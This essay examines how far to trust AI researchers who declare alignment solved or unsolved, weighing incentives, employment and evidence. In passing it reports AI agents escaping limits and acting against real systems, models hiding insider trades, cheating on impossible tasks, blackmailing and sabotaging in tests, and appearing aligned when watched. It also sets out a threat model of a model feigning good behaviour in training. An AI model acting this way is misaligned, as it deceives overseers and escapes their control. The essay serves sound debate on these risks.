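Gabriel Alfour, who has a stake on the other side because he organizes people to slow down AI development, doubts that anybody has discovered a natural abstraction of goodness. He said that if morality were like integration in mathematics, it would have a standard definition, whole classes of solved problems and well-understood tools for solving more, but people still disagree about abortion, euthanasia and prisons. Dalrymple replied that people found the area of a circle centuries before anyone formalized the integral. So goodness could be a natural concept that people have not yet defined, but without an agreed definition, nobody can verify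 that a model has found it.

Alfour also said that models regularly lie to him and that giving Claude Opus more power would go terribly. In his view, much of what people know about goodness lies in the institutions they have built, so a convincing imitation of one decent person would not reproduce it. Dalrymple partly agreed. He would not trust current models with critical tasks unless they used formal verification.

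The objection most relevant to testimony concerns the effects of long exposure. Alfour argued that anyone, however intelligent, who spends enough time with something picks up its associations and tastes, and starts to imagine its reactions when weighing an idea. Dalrymple answered that models adapt to people faster than people adapt to models, but this makes the problem worse if a model adapts by restating the user's existing beliefs more articulately.

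Alfour added that he and others had expected Dalrymple's conversations to restore his old confidence. By Barnett's test of predictability, onlookers learn little from an opinion they could have forecast. This objection is strongest if Alfour and the others thought Dalrymple would be persuaded however the models turned out, because his conversion would then be nearly worthless as evidence. Alfour published no forecast beforehand, so nobody can check how specific his expectation was.

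The two also disagreed about how to guard against deception. Dalrymple recommended insisting on honesty and learning to catch increasingly subtle lies. Alfour thought this was a typical way to get fooled, because a person who stops finding lies may only have reached the limit of what they can detect. Dalrymple replied that he still finds subtle deceptions every day and believes he can perceive a more truthful tendency underneath them. He is therefore not treating a failure to find lies as evidence of honesty, but his optimism rests on his perception of a tendency that the observable behavior does not directly show.

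Alfour said he would instead accept a test in which someone placed models in many realistic moral situations and either classified their conduct or had it assessed by ethics experts both men respected. Such a test would at least let a third person see what had persuaded Dalrymple.

### Fooled, or right?

Ivan Vendrov, who regards Dalrymple as one of the people who best understand the dangers of AI, described two possibilities. If Dalrymple is wrong, the models have convinced an expert that they would stay good at any level of power. That would be alarming, and the field should keep some researchers away from models altogether. If he is right, the technical problem of alignment is nearly solved, and most alignment researchers can stop working on it.

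The dilemma leaves out several possibilities, including that Dalrymple could be wrong without any model having fooled him. People who devote themselves to a subject tend to grow fond of it and excuse its faults, and he was drawn to the idea of wise machines long before any machine could hold a conversation. If that attachment led to his error, the error would be almost no evidence about whether models manipulate people.

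He could also be right about today's models and wrong about their successors. A model might understand goodness thoroughly without being motivated by it, or be motivated by it only while people can correct the model. One reader of *Dialogue* suggested that a large system of models could do harm even if each one has good intentions, for instance when agents with different owners and instructions interact.

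Even if Dalrymple's theory is right, researchers would still have work to do. The theory depends on developers choosing the right kind of training, and some may not. He expects rogue AI systems to exist alongside the good ones, and he admits to "a bit of a gap" in his account of how the good ones would first organize. When others pressed him, Vendrov agreed that researchers were unlikely to get conclusive evidence either way and so would have to keep working.

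A listener who accepted the dilemma as stated would overestimate the probability that alignment is solved, because they would assign it all the probability left over after judging deliberate deception unlikely. If Dalrymple later proved wrong, they would also conclude that models had been scheming, when he might only have been overconfident.

### The escaped agents of summer 2026

In his July interview, which came out before OpenAI gave its account of the agents that had broken loose, Dalrymple said that a big warning shot, "genuinely different from misuse", might make people decide they had been wrong to relax. He thought this fairly unlikely.

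Something like this soon became public. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organization, describes three incidents in which OpenAI or Anthropic models crossed the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. No human had specifically authorized any of these actions, so "misuse" describes them poorly.

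Dalrymple does not appear to have published a new figure since. He could say that he had always expected rogue systems and that the agents came from the kind of training he opposes. But such incidents should be less likely if models are steadily becoming wiser than if they are not. Suppose they had a 30% chance if his optimism is sound and a 70% chance if it is not. A listener who had adopted his 5% should then move to 11%. That is a moderate change, and it would be odd for someone who had been updating on every new model not to update at all on these incidents.

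The incidents also test his main safeguard. In the interview he imagined 20 AI systems working together, each with a one in 1,000 chance per day of turning against its task, and said that a majority would never do so at once. If the failures are independent, he is right, because the chance is less than one in a thousand trillion trillion per day. If a single cause affects all 20, such as a flaw in a model they share, the daily chance is still one in 1,000, or 31% over a year.

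Dalrymple knows that models can fail in the same ways and wants alliances to mix models from several developers, though he thinks giving the same model varied instructions would probably be enough. The summer's events make that view look optimistic. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and even chose leaders.

### Adrià Garriga-Alonso's public case

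Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion through reasoning that others could check. In November 2025 he published an essay arguing that AI models were already largely doing what their developers intended, and asked readers to challenge it. He left his job the next month because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

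One of Garriga-Alonso's examples was an experiment by the safety group Apollo Research, in which a model acting as a stock trader received an illegal tip, traded on it and hid this from its manager. Many people took this as a sign of a deceptive character, but Garriga-Alonso argued that the model had guessed, as an ambitious employee might, that its bosses wanted the profit and preferred not to know. He said the model stopped when the instructions made clear that insider trading was forbidden.

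He also cited work by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who trained a detector to recognize lying from a model's internal activity and then penalized the model when the detector flagged a lie. Lies fell from 25% of cases to 5%. This surprised him because he had expected the model to learn to evade the detector, which the researchers never updated during training. Research at FAR.AI on resistance to manipulative prompts had more mixed results. Larger models learned to resist such prompts from fewer examples, but attackers who used more computing power improved faster than the defenses did.

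Like Leike, Garriga-Alonso argued that developers can learn from repeated failures. He added that no new model would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because training is expensive and improves models slowly, and because progress has been "extremely smooth".

Readers tested his claims against their own experience. One said that models lied to him every day, and posted an example in which ChatGPT had invented quotations from a long scanned document. Another person tried the same request. The free version reported that it could not read the file, and the paid version gave one short quotation that was in the document, apparently from memory. They still disagreed about whether to call the invented quotations lies, but their short exchange had established more than comparing credentials could have. A different reader pointed to Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which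 the model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when told to report the problem instead.

That result counts against Garriga-Alonso's reading of the insider-trading experiment, because here the developer's wishes were explicit. Other replies concerned systems more capable than people. One was that an AI system might not seek power until it was capable enough to recognize its uses, just as a chess program does not steer toward good endgames until it is strong enough to recognize them. Evan Hubinger answered with his own essay, and Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

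Garriga-Alonso was less prominent as a pessimist than Dalrymple, so his change of mind surprises an outsider less. He gave up a job, and that sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. Some who shared his optimism said they had built their careers around a heroic task and found it hard to accept that it might be unnecessary. That reluctance should make safety researchers slower to announce good news, whoever pays them.

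But a reader hardly needs any of this to assess him, because the experiments are public and the replies show the strengths and weaknesses of his case. It gives fair support to the claim that current models mostly behave as intended, but much less to any claim about systems that people can no longer follow. Dalrymple went further and asked listeners to take less on trust than his confidence might suggest, which was honest but leaves them with little to examine.

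### Researchers who became more worried

The standards that weaken Dalrymple's testimony apply equally to researchers who raised their estimates of the risk. The best-known cases date from 2023. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed it. Yoshua Bengio called that spring for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In July he told the US Senate that he and other researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might be a few years or decades away.

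Hinton and Bengio were both speaking against their own life's work. Hinton gave up a position at an AI developer to do so, while Bengio was a university professor whose income did not depend on his view of the risk. They gained an enormous audience, but neither needed fame. Their changes of mind are about as good evidence of sincerity as any in the dispute.

Hinton had also been impressed by what models produced, including one at Google that could explain why a joke was funny. His evidence resembles Dalrymple's, but it concerns an ability. A model that explains new jokes well can explain jokes, whatever lies behind that ability, while a model might give kind answers without being kind. Conversation is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would do if nobody could stop it.

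For the same reason, Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are weaker evidence about alignment than people often suppose. They mainly learned that capable AI was coming sooner. Having less time makes failure more likely, but it doesn't show that the problem is harder than others think. Their expertise was also in building neural networks, not in forecasting how the technology would affect society. Hinton has explained that the higher of the two risk figures MIRI quotes is his own impression, and that he usually gives a lower one out of respect for colleagues who disagree, much as the principle of conformity would recommend. The higher figure is therefore the better one to use as independent evidence, while the lower one reflects his overall judgment.

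A more recent convert is the OpenAI researcher who wrote *Personal Statement on AI Risk* after more than fifteen years in the field and almost five at the company. The researcher had expected language models to become an ordinary, limited technology, as earlier AI methods had, but is now "extremely concerned" and argues that the leading developers' proposals to proceed more carefully are welcome but will not be enough. An employee gains little by telling the public that the employer's plan is inadequate, so there is good reason to think the statement is sincere.

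Its central argument is that models increasingly recognize when people are watching, so researchers are losing the ability to find out how models would behave unobserved. It predicts that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." If this is right, it undermines the evidence from the thousand hours of conversation more than anything Alfour said.

But this argument has a weakness like the one in Dalrymple's theory. He can attribute bad behavior to poor training, and a pessimist who accepts the argument can attribute good behavior to concealment, but neither is entitled to ignore the unwelcome observations. If an aligned model would certainly pass a test and a misaligned one would pass 95% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, which is weak evidence of alignment, while a failure would prove the model misaligned. A pessimist who treats failures as proof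 must therefore also count passes as slight evidence of alignment.

All these researchers changed their minds after seeing new models. Argument alone seems to change minds much less. In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together at length to find out why. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially toward the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. One of the best was independent testers reporting AI systems that could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this happened would close only about one percentage point of the gap.

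Against that background, Dalrymple's drop from 40–50% to 5–8% is remarkable. He had seen models that did not exist at the time of the study, and perhaps they were the strong evidence that the debaters lacked. But he had also spent a thousand hours with a patient and agreeable machine, which the debaters had not. Either difference could explain a change this large, so its size doesn't show which explanation is right.

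## Longtime pessimists who work for AI developers

Neither Dalrymple nor Garriga-Alonso worked for a developer when he became more optimistic, but many of the people who know most about alignment do. If one of these people declared alignment solved, their employer would benefit from the statement and might also have influenced their belief. Joe Carlsmith is a useful case because he publicly described these problems before he joined a developer.

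Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its grants. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knew was to get lucky or to have AI models solve the problem in time, and writing that plan out had made him more pessimistic.

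Joe Carlsmith is a milder pessimist than Yudkowsky, since the double-digit probability he gives could be as low as 10%. But his concern has grown over the years. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. If he declared alignment solved, he would be reversing that trend.

### What he expected the job to do to him

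Carlsmith expected the job to limit what he could say. Under the terms he agreed to, Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He also foresaw pressures outside those terms, such as colleagues' disapproval, access to confidential information, a lack of time, and the extra scrutiny that company employees attract. If he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

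Carlsmith has continued to write and speak publicly since joining Anthropic. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) is the ninth essay in a series on solving alignment that he began before the move, and in March he spoke at Yale Law School about writing documents like Claude's constitution. However, people outside the company cannot tell whether he has held anything back.

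The approval rule could matter a great deal if he declared alignment solved. If his verdict relied on Claude's character, it would concern his own work, and Anthropic would probably have to approve it. The company would have little reason to block good news, but it could block a later essay explaining that the method had failed. People might then hear that he thought alignment was solved without learning that he had changed his mind.

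He also worried that the job would change his beliefs, because a company might be something of an echo chamber and people absorb the views around them. To guard against this, he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently and to rely on having published his main views beforehand. But he declined to promise that he would never move toward his colleagues' opinions, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That was sensible, since a researcher who had ruled out changing his mind could never report that the risk was lower than he had thought. But he still has no sure way to tell whether a change in his views comes from learning something or from absorbing his colleagues' opinions.

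His published views may be more useful to outsiders than to him. In 2025 he objected that people would struggle to evaluate the work of the AI models they relied on, and that researchers could not learn by trial and error when failures would be fatal. If he later declared alignment solved, readers could check whether he had answered both objections or had stopped mentioning them.

Carlsmith's post is less specific about what would make him act. He wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked what conditions would justify that. Unless he specifies them, he could gradually change those conditions without anyone noticing, including himself. Anthony Watts's promise about the temperature record was vague in the same way.

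The longest argument was about Carlsmith's pay. A reader asked why he would accept shares in a company whose models he might have to call unsafe. He replied that the conflict was real, but that he would take the shares for now and reconsider as his role developed. He wanted money to give away and for ordinary reasons such as security and perhaps children. Refusing the shares would have removed a bias that outsiders can verify, though he would still have had a salary to lose. Someone else suggested that an employee with shares is more persuasive inside the company when calling for caution, because caution would cost that employee money too. By the same logic, a shareholder who declared alignment solved would be less persuasive to everyone outside the company.

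### Colleagues and money

An Anthropic employee with shares of their own answered that money was the smaller problem. They said stronger pressures came from their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside knowledge. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the role-assignment experiments suggest that this is a good objection.

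The claim about colleagues is still plausible. Debaters came to believe the side they drew at random, although nobody paid them to. In the revolving-door studies, analysts praised the particular firms that later hired them, which seems to suggest that money was the motive, but a wish to be liked by future colleagues could produce the same pattern.

Colleagues also do not necessarily push everyone toward optimism. Carlsmith believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee. Yet Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes many former colleagues as "terrified" of the systems they are building. Carlsmith's views might drift toward pessimism or optimism depending on whether he spent his days with the safety team or with people who sell the product.

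Some readers thought Carlsmith's move to Anthropic showed poor judgment. One commented that his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith simply gave the objections less weight than this critic did. His job is not a sign that he considers alignment nearly solved. He explained at length that he does not, partly because he feared that joining would signal more trust in the company than he felt.

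### One verdict at three times

Suppose Carlsmith published the same essay, declaring alignment solved for the same stated reasons, at three times: in early 2025, assuming he had not yet discussed a job with Anthropic; while working there; and a year after leaving. The listener again starts at 10%, and the figures for Carlsmith are guesses chosen to show how the considerations combine.

| When he publishes | Chance he would say it whatever the truth | Otherwise, chance he says it if solved / if not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability afterwards |
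|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1% | 0.30 / 0.010 | 15 | 63% |
| While employed | 10% | 0.50 / 0.005 | 5.3 | 37% |
| A year after leaving | 5% | 0.40 / 0.010 | 7.2 | 45% |

In early 2025 his income did not depend on selling AI, and his team's research supported its employer's concern about AI risk. Declaring alignment solved would have gone against years of that work. But he would have had to judge mostly from published results.

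Working for an AI developer gives him more reasons to reach a favorable conclusion, and his employer would welcome one. It also lets him see unpublished results and question the people who produced them, so in the table he is better at recognizing a real solution and half as likely to make an honest mistake. In this example, the access restores only part of the credibility he loses by working there.

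After Carlsmith leaves Anthropic, his salary stops and the company no longer approves his writing, though he must still protect its confidential information. Anthropic once used secret agreements that barred former staff from disparaging it, but Carlsmith notes that it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. His friendships and habits of thought would outlast the salary. After a year away, his knowledge would be a year old, in a field where developers release several new models a year.

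How much credibility he regains by leaving depends on whether pay or colleagues influenced him more. If pay was the main problem, the 5% in the last row may be too high. If he had absorbed his colleagues' way of seeing the evidence, the chance of compromise might stay at 10%, and the listener should end at 32%. That is lower than when he was employed, because he would still be biased but would no longer have access. His reasons for leaving also matter, since praise for Anthropic's methods would be more convincing from someone who had quarreled with the company than from someone who had left to sell those methods to its customers.

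Carlsmith's job does not change the listener's starting probability, the quality of the essay's argument, or what he published before 2025. At all three times, nobody could have tested the verdict on systems far more capable than people.

The worst time for him to publish would have been October 2025, when he was settling terms with Anthropic but did not yet work there. He would have had an employee's incentives without any inside information. With a 10% chance of compromise and the other figures from the first row, the listener should end at 27%.

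### Insiders who say the problem is not solved

Anthropic's own alignment researchers have given no such verdict. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining the company, wrote in November 2025 that current models were "pretty well aligned" and that he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person. But, like Leike, he thought developers had faced only the easy versions of the problem. In the badly behaved models found so far, the bad reasoning has mostly been in plain view.

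Hubinger's essay also makes it possible to check how his views have changed. In early 2024 he had named three ways that training could produce a misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

- Training on text could produce harmful goals by itself (5–10%).
- Later training with rewards could bring out a harmful character that the model had picked up from the text (10–15%).
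- Training on long tasks in the real world could teach a model to seek power (20–25%).

He worried most about the last of these. Companies will pay for a model that can run a business for months, and training on such work rewards gathering money and influence. A model that had developed its own long-term goals would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed them. Because the training would reward only results, it would then stop correcting the model's goals.

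By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had kept behaving as predictors as they grew much larger. He gave no lower figures for the other two, and said developers had done little of the training that would test his main worry. If the three dangers are independent and the other two estimates stood, the midpoints of the ranges give a combined risk of 37% before the revision and 34% after it. He changed only the estimate that the evidence bore on, and for a reason he had published in advance, whereas belief drift would more likely have lowered all three.

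In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This estimate covers a narrower outcome than the earlier figures and a limited period, so it is not a retreat from them. According to Fortune (2026), he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he distinguished this from the danger of existing models, which he called "low".

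Jan Leike's optimism is a different kind of evidence because he was never a pessimist. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that his team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". By January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. After some worrying results in early 2025, he had written an internal memo that he now says "didn't age well". One such problem was his team's models' tendency to blackmail or sabotage people in tests, which fell to nearly zero after the team trained the models to address it.

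Yet *Alignment is not solved* argues that alignment being solvable does not mean it has been solved. His team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on difficult tasks with no clear right answer. They made little progress and did not really know why. Much alignment research consists of such tasks.

A refusal to call the problem solved is more informative from an optimist like Leike, just as a declaration that it is solved is more informative from a pessimist. The optimist in the earlier odds calculation had a 10% chance of declining to call alignment solved if it was, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. A listener who initially saw a 10% chance that alignment was solved should lower that to about 3% if the optimist declines, but only to 7% if a pessimist does. Leike's opinion also has practical consequences, because he is one of the people who, in the words of the AI Futures Project, will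 be "making the judgment calls" about whether the technical problems have been solved.

### Whether warnings help the company

Warnings like Hubinger's appear to go against his employer's interest, but some people think they serve it. By admitting that its product might end the world, a company makes the product sound powerful and itself sound responsible. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took the estimate as either a terrible gaffe or "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

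Anthropic's reputation for caution is valuable to it, and critics have attacked that reputation for this reason. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed a statement, published just before the offering, accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories accept that the danger is real but object to the company getting credit for saying so.

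The marketing theory explains some of Hubinger's statements better than others. Saying "AI could kill all humans" might impress investors, and calling current models low-risk might reassure customers, but it is hard to see how the company gains from an admission that it has no plan. As with Reginald Harris's confession, each part has to be considered separately to judge whose interest it serves.

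In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week, wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things to "sound sensible" for the press but express fear privately. If alarm were a sales technique, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger means what he says and was working on these problems long before language models made money. Coxon and Benton share Hubinger's worries, but they had left the company and no longer needed to protect it.

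It is also possible that the warnings are sincere and carry little risk. After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. An employee whose boss responds like that seems to risk little by speaking. This low risk makes a warning from inside Anthropic weaker evidence, but it would make a solved verdict from the same person somewhat stronger. Employees might call alignment solved just to keep their jobs at a company that punished pessimism, but they have less need to at one where the alignment lead can say publicly that there is no plan.

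### Who leaves and who stays

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he still had shares in OpenAI but had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. Giving up that money suggests that he was sincere.

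He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. He is therefore a good witness to what his colleagues say and how the competition feels from inside. He has no special authority on how hard alignment is, since it was not his field, and he lacks the long public record that would make him a longtime pessimist. Alarm can also bring fame, just as a conversion can. His thread drew 169 million views by paddo's count, 28 times as many as the thread Leike posted when he resigned from OpenAI.

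Benton had already left in late August for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*. In October, Yoshua Bengio asked more people to follow them. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he told researchers at the developers that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and had assumed that others would fix any dangers in time.

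Bengio was a university professor, so his admission of belief drift shows that a job outside the companies doesn't always prevent it. He may well be right, but he also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI, and was recruiting for it when he told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you".

If many worried researchers took his advice, opinion inside the developers would shift even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers are very worried. If half of them leave and a tenth of the others do, the very worried share falls from 40% to 27% (20 of 74). An outsider who surveyed the staff before and after would see confidence rise and might attribute that to new research results.

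The departures would also remove people likely to find the flaws in a bad solution. If each worried researcher has an independent 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 1.5% with 40 researchers and 12% with 20. Both figures are too low because real researchers share blind spots, but losing critics would still make a company's internal agreement less reassuring. Those who left could criticize a published claim, but they wouldn't have the unpublished data.

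Pessimists who remain would also hear fewer objections from colleagues. If colleagues sway judgment more than money does, each departure makes the next person's views a little more likely to drift.

So far, the people who stay do not seem complacent. Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought "the whole thing" might spiral out of control. So staying can reflect resignation as much as optimism. Coxon's exit also made at least some colleagues more outspoken, since Hubinger and another current employee publicly confirmed parts of his account. The people who leave are no more representative than those who stay, because they are likely to be among the most alarmed, and anyone who hears only from them will overestimate how worried the staff as a whole is.

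### Access and independence

Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have "access to vastly more information" than the public. Benton warns that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Researchers have to stay at a company to keep seeing this evidence, but staying makes them somewhat less credible when they describe it.

In Carlsmith's example, his verdict as an outsider in early 2025 had a likelihood ratio of about 15. An insider who recognized every real solution and never made an honest mistake could match that only if the chance of compromise was below about 6.5%. With the more modest benefits of access assumed in the table, the chance would have to be below about 3%. Few listeners could be that sure that an employee was not compromised when the employee's pay, friends and daily work all depend on the company.

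The benefits of access may be smaller still for a verdict about systems far more capable than people. Hubinger and Leike agree that their field has not yet met the hardest part of the problem, so there is little inside evidence about it. Access is much more useful for judging whether current models behave as intended. An insider who has read thousands of records of a model's actions may well deserve more trust on that question than an independent critic who has read a few published examples.

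Outside evaluators can have some access to a developer's unpublished work and some independence from the developer. METR does not build frontier models, but it investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee declared alignment solved, evaluators like METR could examine the unpublished results without depending on the developer for their salaries. They would still need the company's permission, and Benton argues that companies should be required to submit to such assessments.
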